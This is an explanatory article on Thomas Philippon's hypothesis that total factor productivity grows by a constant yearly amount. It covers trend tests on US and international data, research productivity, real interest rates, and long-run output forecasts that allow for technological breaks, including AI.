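# Thomas Philippon's additive growth: the productivity slowdown and long-run forecasts

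## What additive growth is and why percentage growth falls

Additive growth is the hypothesis that total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from each combined unit of capital and labour, rises by a steady amount each year. Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, proposed it in 2022. Since the 1950s, growth economists have mostly assumed that TFP rises by a steady percentage. When TFP rises by the same amount each year, its percentage growth falls because that amount is added to a higher level each time. If the hypothesis holds, the long fall in US productivity growth rates needs no special cause, and forecasts that compound a fixed rate are too high.

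Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, first set out the argument on 14 April 2022 in a Centre for Economic Policy Research discussion paper. A National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper came out the same month and was revised in May. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, reworked the text in January 2023, and a further version followed in June. The most recent full treatment is by Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, a February 2026 draft that became NBER working paper 35415 in July. The claim has narrowed since 2022, when Philippon wrote that the additive model beat the exponential one in every country with data. In the July 2026 abstract, Jones and colleagues call US growth "conditionally additive" and describe the international series as consistent with that. The additive rule is called model D in 2022 and model A from 2023, while the exponential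 rule is model G throughout.

### Total factor productivity as a residual

Nobody observes TFP directly. Economists infer it from a production function, usually this one:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour (here, hours worked) and A is TFP. The New South Wales Treasury paper *Trends in productivity* (2023) calls the exponent α the elasticity, or factor share, of capital, meaning that 1% more capital raises output by α%. It is usually near 0.3 or one third. Statistics exist for Y, K and L, so A is calculated as the value that makes the equation hold. In growth rates, TFP growth is roughly output growth, minus α times the growth of capital, minus (1−α) times the growth of labour. Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and hours by 1%, with α at one third. Capital then accounts for 1.33 points of output growth and labour for 0.67, which leaves 1 point for TFP.

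Robert Solow found in 1957 that about 80% of the historical growth in US labour productivity came from the TFP residual rather than from additional capital per worker, as Baily (2023) recounts. The residual captures new technology and better management, but also errors in measuring capital. Philippon relies mostly on a series by Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat that measures labour in raw hours, so a better-educated workforce also raises measured TFP.

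### The two growth rules

The exponential rule is the formula for compound interest:

A(t+τ) = A(t)(1+g)^τ

Here g is a constant growth rate and τ a number of years. Each year's gain is proportional to the level TFP has already reached. The additive rule works like simple interest:

A(t+τ) = A(t) + bτ

The increment b does not depend on the level of TFP. Both rules describe an expected path, and actual TFP varies a good deal around it from year to year.

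For the United States after the Second World War, Philippon sets TFP to 1 in 1947 and estimates an increment of 0.0245 a year. That is growth of 2.45% in the first year. After 40 years TFP has reached 1 + 40 × 0.0245 = 1.98, so the same increment is growth of only 1.2%. After 60 years the level is 2.47 and growth is 1.0%. Percentage growth falls even though the economy adds as much productivity in 2007 as it did in 1947. If TFP had instead compounded at 2.45% a year, it would have reached 2.63 after 40 years and 4.27 after 60, and the gain in the sixtieth year would have been about four times the gain in the first.

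Growth rates under the additive rule fall quickly at first and then more slowly. TFP takes about 41 years to double from its 1947 level and another 82 to double again. Each doubling halves the growth rate, which approaches zero but never reaches it.

The size of the increment b depends on the base year, the year in which TFP is set to 1. If that year is 1987 instead of 1947, the same straight line has an increment of 0.0124. Philippon also finds lasting changes in the size of the increment around 1650, 1830 and 1930, and the additive rule applies only between these breaks. Extending the 1890–1933 increment backwards from 1890 would bring TFP to zero in 1831, so the increment must have been smaller at some earlier date.

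### Why output does not grow in a straight line

Unlike total factor productivity, output per hour does not rise by a fixed amount each year, because capital responds to productivity.

Dividing the production function by hours gives y = A k^α, where y is output per hour (labour productivity) and k is capital per hour. If k never changed, y would follow A along a straight line. But higher TFP makes each machine more productive, so firms install more machines until the return on the last one has fallen back to its cost. The return on an extra unit of capital is αA k^(α−1). Setting this equal to a constant cost, which Philippon writes as χ, and rearranging gives:

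k^(1−α) = (α/χ) A

Capital per hour is therefore proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Substituting this into y = A k^α shows that output per hour, y, is also proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). With α at one third, the exponent is 1.5, so doubling TFP multiplies output per hour by about 2.8.

Differentiation gives a yearly gain in output per hour proportional to b × A^(α/(1−α)). With α at one third, the gain is proportional to b times the square root of A, so it keeps growing as TFP rises. The growth rate of output per hour is 1/(1−α) times b/A, or one and a half times the growth rate of TFP, and both rates fall towards zero as TFP rises. The table applies these formulas to the US increment of 0.0245, with TFP and output per hour both equal to 1 in 1947. Its figures are calculated, not taken from the national accounts.

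| Year | TFP | TFP growth | Output per hour | Yearly gain in output per hour | Growth of output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.00 | 2.45% | 1.00 | 0.037 | 3.7% |
| 1967 | 1.49 | 1.6% | 1.82 | 0.045 | 2.5% |
| 1987 | 1.98 | 1.2% | 2.79 | 0.052 | 1.9% |
| 2007 | 2.47 | 1.0% | 3.88 | 0.058 | 1.5% |

Between 1947 and 2007, the growth rate of output per hour fell by more than half, while the yearly gain rose by more than half. This is why Philippon insists that additive growth is not stagnation. He estimates the gain around 2010 at about $1,560 a year per full-time worker.

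Philippon writes in the 2022 paper that labour productivity increments increase "with the square of the time horizon", but this does not follow from his own formula. Under that formula, the gains rise with the square root of TFP when α has its usual value of about one third, and would rise with the square of TFP only if α were two thirds. By 2007 TFP is 2.47 times its 1947 level, so the square root makes the yearly gain 1.6 times as large as at the start, whereas the square would make it 6.1 times as large. The June 2023 version omits the sentence.

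The derivation also assumes a constant cost of capital and this particular production function. Philippon concedes that the assumptions are certainly wrong in many cases but defends them as a useful approximation. In a fuller version of the model, where households choose how much to save, the real interest rate gradually falls to the rate at which households discount the future as growth slows. The exponent 1/(1−α) then describes the long run and is only approximate before that.

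A more serious question is which measure of productivity grows linearly. Economists can also write technology as multiplying labour alone, Y = K^α (ZL)^(1−α), in which case Z equals A^(1/(1−α)). If A is linear, Z and output per hour rise by larger amounts each year, whereas if Z is linear, output per hour in the long run rises by the same amount each year. Using US business data compiled by the economist John Fernald, Philippon found that a linear A that includes the effects of education was about as plausible as a linear Z applied to a workforce of improving quality. Annual gains in output per hour grow in both cases, but both depend on rising education. Philippon warns that if the schooling gains of the twentieth century cannot be repeated, growth could fall to the slower path, on which the annual gains stay constant.

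### Ideas that add and ideas that multiply

Philippon summarizes the hypothesis this way: "New ideas add to our stock of knowledge; they do not multiply it." In the June 2023 version, Philippon (2023) traces exponential growth in the standard theory to a single assumption, that the number of new ideas available is proportional to the number of products already invented. Under that assumption, an economy with twice as many past inventions makes twice as many new ones. If a given population instead has the same flow of new ideas regardless of how many products have already been invented, growth is additive.

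Under additive growth, inventions can still help later inventors. Philippon's example is the microscope, which leads to new molecules and then to better health, a spillover he counts as limited. For exponential growth, the molecules would have to help make better microscopes, which would lead to better molecules, and so on without end. He thinks such cases are rare, though he allows that computer chips come closer to this pattern. His 2022 newspaper column, *Here’s the Secret Ingredient in Economic Growth*, gives the example of a factory in which each generation of robots builds a better one.

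David Weil, an economist at Brown University, objects in the same column that an invention which makes the economy 5% more productive also gives the next inventor a better laboratory. This is a fair description of a spillover, but it doesn't establish how strong the spillover is. In a formula from the growth theorist Chad Jones, the yearly gain in TFP is proportional to A^φ when research effort is constant, where A is the level of TFP. Growth is exponential if φ is 1 and additive if φ is 0. If φ is between 0 and 1, the gains rise with the level of TFP but less than proportionally, so percentage growth would fall even if Weil is right that inventions help later inventors. Jones and colleagues think φ is close to zero for the economy as a whole, but say this does not rule out positive research spillovers between firms.

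Philippon added a thought experiment to a later version of the paper to show why this matters. US productivity surged in the 1930s, as factories and households adopted electricity and the internal combustion engine on a large scale. He asks how much richer the country would be today if the surge had come 20 years earlier.

For this exercise Philippon sets TFP to 1 in 1890. On that scale the increment was 0.017 before 1933 and 0.057 afterwards, and TFP stood at about 1.75 when the change came, so the growth rate jumped from about 1% to 3.3%. In the exponential model, an earlier surge means 20 more years with 2.3 points of additional growth. Compounded, that makes TFP 58% higher, and because every later gain is proportional to the level, it is still 58% higher today. Capital then responds, and raising 1.58 to the power 1.5 gives output about 100% higher. In the additive model, the earlier surge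 adds 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 to the level of TFP and nothing further. Against a level of about 8 today that is 10%, or about 15% in output once capital has responded. (The inputs are rough: an increment of 0.057 from 1933 reaches only about 6.7 by 2019, not 8.)

Philippon calls the exponential answer "wildly implausible". It implies that a 20-year difference in the timing of one wave of technology, a century ago, would be worth a second US economy today, or more than $20 trillion a year. The exponential model also makes the 58% lead in TFP permanent, so its absolute size grows without limit. In the additive model, the lead stays at 0.8 in absolute terms and shrinks in relative terms, to 5% by the time TFP reaches 16.

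However, the larger figure's implausibility does not show that the exponential model is wrong. Nobody can rerun the 1910s with earlier electrification, and someone who believes that discoveries contribute strongly to later ones has no reason to find the figure absurd. The contrast is also large largely because it uses the 3.3% growth rate at the moment of the break, which TFP did not sustain. Philippon's own TFP levels, 1.75 in the early 1930s and about 8 in 2019, imply average growth of about 1.8% a year after the break. An exponential model with that rate after the surge and 1% before it would put TFP today about 17% higher and output about 26% higher, which is much closer to the additive answer. The thought experiment is better at explaining the slogan than at supporting it. It no longer appears in the 2026 draft, where Jones and colleagues base their argument on how well each rule forecasts.

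## How to tell whether productivity has slowed since the 1970s

Economists who expect constant percentage growth report a slowdown whenever the growth rate falls, but under additive growth, productivity slows only when the increments get smaller. The same TFP series can show a slowdown by one definition and not the other, so it makes sense to calculate both growth rates and increments and test each for a trend.

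### Testing growth rates and increments for a trend

The choice of series can change the result. The Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat series covers the whole US economy, including government and households, and measures labour in raw hours. John Fernald's series covers only business. It corrects for how intensively firms use their machines and workers, and it counts an hour from a better-educated worker as more labour.

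The next step is to calculate the growth rate and the increment for each year, with the increment as a percentage of base-year TFP. If TFP is 1.00 in the base year and later rises from 2.00 to 2.03 in one year, growth that year is 1.5% and the increment is 3%. Regressing each measure on the calendar year gives its average yearly change. Dividing that change by its standard error gives the t-statistic, and a value above about 2 or below about -2 would be unlikely if there were no trend.

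Philippon ran these regressions in 2022 on US data for 1947–2019:

| Measure | Average | Change per year | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate, Fernald's series without gains from education | 1.31% | −0.026 | −3.3 |
| Increment, Fernald's series without gains from education | 2.11% of 1947 level | −0.015 | −1.1 |
| Increment, Fernald's series with gains from education | 2.76% of 1947 level | −0.002 | −0.1 |
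| Increment, Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat series | 2.50% of 1947 level | −0.003 | −0.3 |

The growth rate of TFP clearly falls, from around 2% in the early 1950s to about 0.5% after 2010, but the increment has no visible trend in either series that counts education as part of TFP.

Philippon describes the estimate of −0.002 as "rather precisely estimated at 0", which is too strong. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the 95% range runs from roughly −0.033 to +0.029. At the lower end of that range, the increment would have shrunk from 3.9% of the 1947 level to 1.6% over the period. Steady exponential growth would have required the increment to rise by about 0.04 a year, which is outside the range. The regression is therefore stronger evidence against constant percentage growth than for a constant increment.

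Fernald multiplies hours by an index of labour quality, Q, which he estimates from the wages of workers with different schooling. This counts gains from schooling as extra labour, so his TFP excludes them. Philippon includes them by multiplying Fernald's TFP by Q^(1−α). By 2019, TFP was about 3.0 times its 1947 level with these gains included and 2.5 times with them excluded.

Without education, the fitted increment falls by about 40%, from 2.6% of the 1947 level to 1.6%. With a t-statistic of −1.1, this drop could be chance or a real slowdown that 72 noisy observations are too few to confirm. Philippon concedes that the additive model reduces the slowdown puzzle in this series but doesn't eliminate it.

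Whether to count education as part of productivity depends on the question. Philippon points out that Solow counted better education as "technical change", and a forecaster of output per hour has reason to do the same. Someone asking whether technology itself has slowed should exclude education, which gives the less reassuring answer.

### The abrupt drop around 1973

With Philippon's constant increment of 0.0245, TFP growth would fall smoothly from about 1.5% in 1973 to 1.1% in 1995 and 0.9% in 2019. In the usual account, US productivity growth instead dropped abruptly around 1973, revived from about 1995 to 2004 and then slumped again.

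The table below compares the two. The first column of figures gives average TFP growth in private nonfarm business, from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *MFP, output, and combined inputs* (MFP, or multifactor productivity, is another name for TFP). The other two columns are calculated from those rounded averages. One shows the growth that a constant increment would have produced between the same starting and finishing levels, and the other converts the official growth rates into increments.

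| Period | Official growth | Growth with a constant increment | Official increment, % of 1948 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–60 | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.9 |
| 1960–73 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 2.8 |
| 1973–81 | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.0 |
| 1981–97 | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.2 |
| 1997–2005 | 1.7% | 0.9% | 3.2 |
| 2005–18 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.8 |

Productivity in this series still slows when measured in increments, which average 2.3% of the 1948 level before 1973 and 1.2% after it. The official series treats better education as labour input, as Fernald's does, so it is closest to the second row of the regression table. A straight line fitted to these increments would fall by only about 0.013 a year, close to the −0.015 in that row, because the surge of 1997–2005 came late and raises the end of the line. A trend regression is a weak test for this kind of history, so anyone using one should also compare averages by period.

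*Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession* (Fernald 2014) tests US business output per hour for sudden changes in its average growth rate. It finds breaks in 1973, in the mid-1990s and around the end of 2003, though the last two dates move by a year or two depending on the measure of output. Additive growth can produce a falling growth rate, but not the faster growth that followed the mid-1990s break.

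Additive growth also cannot explain the size of the slowdown after 2004. *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017) reports that growth in business output per hour fell from 3.2% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3% in 2004–15, and that TFP accounted for 60–65% of the drop. A constant increment of 0.0245 would have lowered growth in output per hour by less than 0.2 percentage points between those periods, but growth actually fell by 1.9 points.

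Jones and colleagues say the additive model predicts "the correct path of TFP slowdown". Their chart compares a constant increment with an eleven-year moving average of growth, which smooths out abrupt changes, so it supports the claim of a long decline but can't establish when growth slowed. They also estimate versions of both models that allow two breaks. In the exponential version, growth steps down around the 1950s or 1960s, earlier than the usual date. In the additive version, the increment clearly rises around the 1930s, and there is little sign of a second break. Their series covers the whole economy and includes gains from education, which may partly explain why it shows a smaller drop in 1973 than the official series.

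Philippon speculates that the slowdown of the late 1970s reflects the fading of electricity's effect on growth, and that the pickup in the late 1980s reflects information technology. Fernald similarly argues that computers and the internet raised the level of productivity over several years, after which growth returned to its earlier pace. As evidence, he notes that the slowdown of the 2000s was sharpest in industries that produce or intensively use information technology. According to a Cato Institute paper, the industries that produce it account for most US TFP growth since the 1970s slowdown, although they make up only 2.5% of output.

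Philippon leaves open whether a general-purpose technology raises the increment permanently or temporarily. If the effect fades after a few decades, the increment is not constant between the breaks of 1650, 1830 and 1930. The additive model removes the need to explain why US growth was lower in the 2010s than in the 1950s, but it does not explain the weak years after 1973 and after 2005.

### Comparing countries by their increments

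Increments are also useful for comparing countries, provided they share a unit. Philippon measures each country's yearly gain in units of US TFP in 1947:

| | 1947–1990 | 1991–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| Euro area | 0.037 | 0.016 |
| Japan | 0.029 | 0.012 |
| Denmark | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Sweden | 0.022 | 0.028 |

The euro area and Japan slowed sharply even by the additive standard. Some decline was likely once they had finished adopting technology already in use in the United States. But that would explain a fall only to the US increment, and their increments fell to little more than half of it. Over 29 years, the euro area's shortfall of 0.011 a year added up to about 12% of the 2019 level of US TFP.

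Growth rates understate such differences. Denmark's increment since 1991 is 63% larger than the euro area's, but Danish TFP was 13% higher in 2019, so at 2019 levels its growth rate would be only about 44% higher. Philippon argues that every country appears to fail against the exponential benchmark, which leaves little for policy to explain. Against the additive benchmark, Denmark and Sweden have kept pace with the United States, while the euro area has not.

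Philippon's use of 1991 as the dividing year calls for some caution. He picked it because euro-area TFP was then at its peak relative to the US level, which tends to exaggerate the contrast between the two halves. For the United States, it also groups the weak years after 1973 with the strong ones before them. In the official US series, the increment is half as large after 1973 as before it, but slightly larger after 1997 than before it.

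But Europe's slowdown does not depend on that choice. Inklaar (2020), in *Does Disappointing European Productivity Growth Reflect a Slowing Trend?*, reports that European economies stopped converging on the US level of TFP after the mid-1990s, that some began to fall behind, and that their trend growth was already low before the 2008 financial crisis. Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic (2025), in *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies*, trace the slowdown of the mid-2000s in both the United States and the large European countries mainly to TFP, even after allowing for measurement problems. Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues (2021), in *Why is Productivity slowing down?*, reviewed five advanced economies and concluded that no single explanation was enough to account for the slowdown.

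### Are ideas getting harder to find?

A well-known rival explanation for slower growth, proposed by Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), is that research has become less productive. They define research productivity as the growth rate that a given number of researchers can sustain. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace takes about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s, so they conclude that research productivity in chips has fallen by the same factor.

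Alexey Guzey and co-authors replied in 2021 that this conclusion depends on the exponential benchmark. If the number of transistors doubles every two years for 40 years, the number added per year rises about a million-fold. Even with 18 times as many researchers, research productivity measured as transistors added per researcher each year rises more than 50,000-fold. Philippon thinks Moore's law is probably better than linear but worse than exponential, since it takes ever more researchers to sustain.

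For the whole economy, measuring TFP growth by increments instead of growth rates removes only part of the decline in research productivity. Suppose the number of researchers rises tenfold while TFP's growth rate halves and its increment stays the same. Research productivity then falls by a factor of 20 when measured by growth rates and by a factor of 10 when measured by increments.

The same difficulty appears in Chad Jones's formula once it includes the number of researchers, R:

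Ȧ = A^φ × R

Ȧ is the yearly gain in TFP. If φ is 0, the gain is proportional to research effort, R, so ten times as many researchers should produce ten times the gain. The gain is then constant only if R is constant. If R rises tenfold while TFP rises 2.76 times, as in Philippon's postwar path, a constant gain requires φ to be about −2.3. Past discoveries would then make new ones much harder, which is close to what Bloom and his co-authors argue.

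Jones and colleagues infer a φ close to zero from the path of TFP alone, and they acknowledge that the additive model does not solve the research puzzle. They also note that formal research spending covers only a fraction of innovative activity and that most data from before the Second World War are missing. Better data might shrink the puzzle, but nobody has shown that they would remove it.

In the 2022 paper, Philippon mentions two ways that TFP could rise by a constant amount each year even as research effort grows. Additional researchers may spread out over a growing variety of products, so that each product improves no faster. Research may also have steeply diminishing returns. For example, if the stock of knowledge S grows in proportion to research effort, and TFP equals the logarithm of S, then constant percentage growth in research effort eventually makes S grow by a constant percentage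 too, so TFP rises by the same amount every year.

This second solution is awkward for forecasters because it makes constant TFP increments depend on a research workforce that keeps growing. If the number of researchers levelled off, S would grow linearly and the TFP increments would shrink towards zero.

More recent evidence casts doubt on whether ideas have become scarcer. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input increased. Firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster growth in output per hour, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. But the average growth of firms, controlling for growth in patenting, declined.

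Patents measure ideas imperfectly, since firms can patent smaller advances or patent more often for legal reasons. Still, the findings suggest that the slowdown was not caused by a fall in the output of research laboratories. Additive growth in firms' productivity could also explain why percentage growth falls at a given rate of patent growth, although other causes would produce the same pattern.

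### Secular stagnation and falling interest rates

Secular stagnation means a long period of weak growth and low real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation). The abstract of Philippon's first version, from April 2022, lists falling real interest rates among the model's predictions, though his papers on additive growth do not present it as a theory of secular stagnation.

The prediction comes from the way households save. Someone who gives up a unit of consumption this year can lend it at the real rate r and consume 1 + r units next year. In the standard model, the value of an extra unit is c^(−γ), where c is consumption and γ measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value. Households also discount next year by a factor of 1 + ρ, where ρ is their impatience. They are content with their saving when the two options are worth the same:

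c₀^(−γ) = (1 + r) c₁^(−γ) / (1 + ρ)

Rearranging gives (c₁/c₀)^γ = (1 + r)/(1 + ρ). For small rates, taking logarithms turns this into:

r = ρ + γ × growth of consumption per person

People who expect to be much richer next year will save only if the interest rate is high. As growth slows, a lower rate is enough.

Philippon uses γ = 2 in his simulations. Suppose ρ is 1% and consumption grows as fast as output per hour in the additive model. With the increment of 0.0245, consumption grows by 2.2% in 1973, 1.8% in 1990 and 1.3% in 2019. The real interest rate should then be about 5.5% in 1973, 4.6% in 1990 and 3.7% in 2019, and continue to fall towards 1%.

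Actual rates have moved in this direction for part of the period. Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2019) report in a working paper that real interest rates and productivity growth have both fallen in most advanced economies since the early 1990s. Aghion (2019), in lecture slides, dates the decline in long-term real rates to the mid-1980s. But in the United States, the ten-year Treasury yield minus inflation fell by about three percentage points between 1990 and 2019, to near zero. The additive model implies a fall roughly a third as large, to near 3.7%.

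The rest of the record of real interest rates fits the model poorly. Ten-year Treasury yields were below inflation in the mid-1970s but about eight percentage points above it in 1983 and 1984, after the Federal Reserve tightened policy to reduce inflation. After 2021, the yield on ten-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds rose from about −1% to more than 2% within two years. Slowly falling growth cannot produce either rise. Monetary policy, government borrowing and the demand for safe assets can move real rates by far more than the model's trend does.

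Falling interest rates are also weak evidence for choosing between the additive and exponential models. Philippon simulated an economy without growth in which productivity suddenly begins to rise by 2% a year. With γ = 2, the short-term rate rises by 1.71 points if households expect additive growth and by 1.68 if they expect exponential growth. The 20-year rate rises by 2.68 points with additive expectations and 3.24 with exponential ones. An economist who keeps the exponential model but repeatedly lowers the assumed growth rate would therefore also predict lower interest rates.

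Low interest rates may be a cause of slow productivity growth as well as a result of it. Bergeaud and colleagues model a loop in which low rates make less productive investments worthwhile, which slows productivity growth and lowers rates further. Without a new technological shock, the economy in their model settles at low growth and low rates. Aghion similarly suggests that cheap credit keeps inefficient firms in business and discourages more innovative ones from entering.

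The best-known theory of secular stagnation is that demand is too weak. Alvin Hansen argued in the 1930s that slower population growth and a lack of investment opportunities could leave spending too low for full employment. Lawrence Summers revived the idea in 2013, arguing that people may want to save more than firms want to invest even at very low interest rates. On this view, output falls short of what the economy could produce, and governments can help by spending more. In the additive model, by contrast, growth slows even when every worker and machine is in use. Fernald also dates the US slowdown to several years before the recession of 2007–09, which is a problem for explanations that begin with that recession.

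Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, blames weak innovation instead. He argues that information technology has been less transformative than earlier industrial revolutions. *The circular relationship between productivity growth and real interest rates* (Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat, 2019) uses the term secular stagnation in Gordon's sense. The economist Gregory Mankiw remarked in *Here's the Secret Ingredient in Economic Growth* that Philippon's approach leads to an expectation similar to Gordon's, that past growth rates will not return. But if Gordon is right about information technology, productivity increments should have become smaller. Philippon's whole-economy figures show larger increments since 1991, at 0.027 a year against 0.023 before. The official business series fits Gordon's account better, because its increments since 2005 have been half their postwar average.

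## How to forecast output several decades ahead

An additive forecast of output takes five steps. The numbers below come from Philippon's 2022 example, which runs from 2020 to 2060 and holds population constant. He used Fernald's business data and counted gains from education as part of TFP.

1. Estimate the increment. With TFP set to 1 in 1947, it averaged 0.027 a year over the 40 years before 2020.
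2. Extend TFP in a straight line. TFP was about 3 in 2020, so it reaches 3 + 40 × 0.027 = 4.08 in 2060, or 1.36 times its 2020 level.
3. Raise that ratio to the power 1/(1−α), which adds the capital that firms install as TFP rises. With α at one third, 1.36^1.5 = 1.59.
4. Multiply by the growth in hours worked. Philippon assumes none, so output also reaches 1.59 times its 2020 level. If hours grew by 0.3% a year, output would reach 1.79 times that level.
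5. Allow for breaks in the increment. The figure of 1.59 leaves them out.

Setting α at 0.3 instead of one third lowers the answer only to 1.55. The years used to estimate the increment matter much more. In the official US series, which excludes gains from education, the average increment since 1948 would raise output per hour to 1.49 times its 2018 level after 40 years. The smaller average increment of 2005–18 would raise it to only 1.23 times. For his forecasting tests, Philippon updates the estimate every year, giving the newest increment a weight of 5%. The estimate then responds about as quickly as a 20-year moving average, so a decade of weak growth lowers it but does not outweigh all the earlier years.

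### Comparing the additive and exponential forecasts

For the exponential forecast, Philippon compounds TFP growth of 1.2% a year, the average over the same 40 years, and applies the same exponent. Output reaches about twice its 2020 level (1.012^60). His two-standard-error range is 1.6 to 2.6 times that level, compared with 1.42 to 1.76 for the additive forecast. The exponential range is as wide as all of US output in 2020, about $21 trillion, and Philippon finds it hard to see how such a forecast is useful.

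A narrow range can still be inaccurate. Both ranges reflect uncertainty about the average trend but leave out future yearly shocks. If those shocks are independent and as large as in the past 40 years, they roughly double the variance, which widens the additive range to about 1.35 to 1.83. Neither range allows for breaks or for the chance that the forecaster chose the wrong growth rule.

Under the same assumptions, output in 2100 is about 2.3 times its 2020 level in the additive forecast and 4.2 times in the exponential one. Much of this gap comes from the starting growth rate. An increment of 0.027 on a level of 3 is growth of 0.9%, whereas the exponential forecast starts at 1.2%. If TFP compounded at 0.9% instead, output would reach 1.71 times its 2020 level in 2060 and 2.9 times in 2100. Keeping the exponential rule but starting from a realistic current growth rate therefore removes about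 three quarters of the difference in 2060 and about two thirds in 2100.

### Choosing which measure of productivity is linear

The additive forecast also depends on which rises in a straight line, TFP or labour-augmenting productivity (the Z that multiplies labour alone). If TFP is linear, the yearly gain in output per hour in the example rises from 1.35% of the 2020 level in 2020 to 1.6% of that level in 2060. If labour-augmenting productivity is linear and already includes education, the long-run yearly gain stays at about 1.1% of the 2020 level.

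The table extends each assumption using the average increments that Philippon estimated for 1947–2019. Its figures are multiples of output per hour in 2020.

| Assumption | 2060 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear TFP, including education | 1.59 | 2.26 |
| Linear labour-augmenting productivity, including education | 1.44 | 1.88 |
| Linear labour-augmenting productivity, with no further gains from education | 1.41 | 1.82 |
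| TFP compounding at 0.9% a year | 1.71 | 2.93 |
| TFP compounding at 1.2% a year | 2.05 | 4.19 |

Philippon prefers to assume that TFP including education grows linearly, partly because he then has to forecast only one variable. The alternative is to assume that labour-augmenting productivity including education grows linearly. He calls this counterfactual because its increments grew over the period, but the t-statistic on that growth is only 1.1, too small to rule out constant increments.

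The linear TFP forecast assumes that past gains in education will continue or that something else will replace them. If schooling stopped improving in 2020, the third row would be the better forecast, and it puts output per hour in 2060 about 11% below the first row. Philippon raises a similar concern about talent. He cites research by Chang-Tai Hsieh and co-authors, who attribute 20 to 40% of growth in US output per hour over 60 years to women and Black men entering occupations that had been largely closed to them. That improvement has a limit, so an increment estimated from those years may be too high for the long run.

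### Allowing for breaks

Since good TFP data begin only in 1890, Philippon estimates earlier levels from British income per person. To do this, he assumes that hours per person and the capital share were stable, and he calls these assumptions "heroic". The break around 1650 is the least secure of the three, because people may simply have begun to work more as cottage industries spread. The 1830 break fits the usual history of industrialisation better.

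To combine these breaks with additive growth, Philippon proposes a hybrid model. In most years the increment b stays the same, but each year there is a small probability p that it resets to a fraction ξ of current TFP:

b(t+1) = b(t), with probability 1−p

b(t+1) = ξ A(t), with probability p

The model is purely additive if p is 0 and gives exponential growth if p is 1, because the increment is then always proportional to TFP. Philippon puts p at 0.5% to 1% a year. He ties the new increment to the level of TFP because a general-purpose technology, one used across most of the economy, can improve many existing technologies at once.

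The table gives his 2022 estimates, with TFP set to 1 in 1890. The last column shows the result of applying each ξ to the TFP level of 3 in the 2020 forecast, compared with the current increment of 0.027.

| Break | TFP at the break | New increment | ξ | Increment if repeated now, relative to 0.027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1650 | 0.4 | 0.0014 | 0.35% | 0.4 times |
| About 1830 | 0.7 | 0.0058 | 0.82% | 0.9 times |
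| About 1930 | 1.75 | 0.057 | 3.26% | 3.6 times |

In the model, a break replaces the old increment instead of adding to it. The last column shows the odd result that a new technology with the ξ of 1650 or 1830 would slow productivity growth today, and only one with the ξ of the 1930s would speed it up.

With p between 0.5% and 1%, the chance of at least one break within 40 years is 1 − (1−p)^40, or 18% to 33%. Breaks also change the prediction for the very long run. Each year, the expected increment changes by p(ξA − b). If expected TFP eventually grows at a constant rate λ, then b = λA, and the increment must also grow at rate λ. Substituting gives:

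λ² = p(ξ − λ)

With p at 1% and ξ at its historical mean of about 1.5%, λ is about 0.8% a year, so expected TFP grows at that rate indefinitely. Growth tends to zero only if breaks stop. This estimate depends on three breaks, and mostly on the one in the 1930s. In the June 2023 version, Philippon raises ξ to 0.94% for 1830 and 4.4% for 1930, which raises the long-run rate to nearly 1%.

In a forecast to 2060, breaks widen the range more than they move the central estimate. With the 2022 values and p at 1%, allowing for breaks raises expected TFP in 2060 from 4.08 to about 4.24. But if a break with the ξ of the 1930s came in 2040, output in 2060 would be 2.7 times its 2020 level once capital had adjusted, which is above the top of both Philippon's additive and exponential ranges. A forecaster can show this as a separate scenario with its own probability, since it would be hidden in a slightly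 higher central estimate.

Forecasters may also be slow to recognise a break. Philippon's calculations suggest that an observer in 1830 would not have understood the change until about 1850. For the 1930s break, the estimate that Jones and colleagues update each year reaches its new level only around 1950. Neither of their models could forecast the change, so both produced forecasts for the 1950s that were too low.

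Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, objects in *Is growth linear, not exponential?* (The Roots of Progress) that the hybrid model doesn't explain how often breaks occur or how large they are. Because growth has accelerated over the very long run, he would expect breaks to become larger and closer together, but a constant p gives no reason to expect either. The estimates support Crawford on size, since ξ rises at each break, but are less clear on timing. The first two gaps between breaks lasted about 180 and 100 years. If the third had shrunk in the same proportion, it would have ended in the mid-1980s, when Philippon finds no break.

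Crawford also asks whether the next general-purpose technology is late, and why computers have not produced a break. Under the hybrid model, the probability of going 90 years without a break is 40% if p is 1% and 64% if p is 0.5%, so a gap that long is unremarkable. But this only shows that the model is compatible with almost any timing. Three breaks are too few to estimate a trend in their size or spacing, so it is better to treat p and ξ as assumptions to vary than as measured constants.

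### AI as a possible break

Philippon wrote in 2022 that exponential growth in services seemed "all but impossible short of a true AI revolution". The remark does not appear in the June 2023 version, and the February 2026 draft does not discuss AI.

In the hybrid model, AI could cause a break like that of the 1930s. At a TFP level of 3, such a break would raise the annual increment from 0.027 to 0.098, and TFP growth from 0.9% to 3.3% a year. On the series that starts in 1890, where Philippon puts current TFP at about 8 and the increment at 0.057, the increment would rise 4.6-fold instead of 3.6-fold. Percentage growth would then decline again as TFP rose, unless the technology kept raising the increment.

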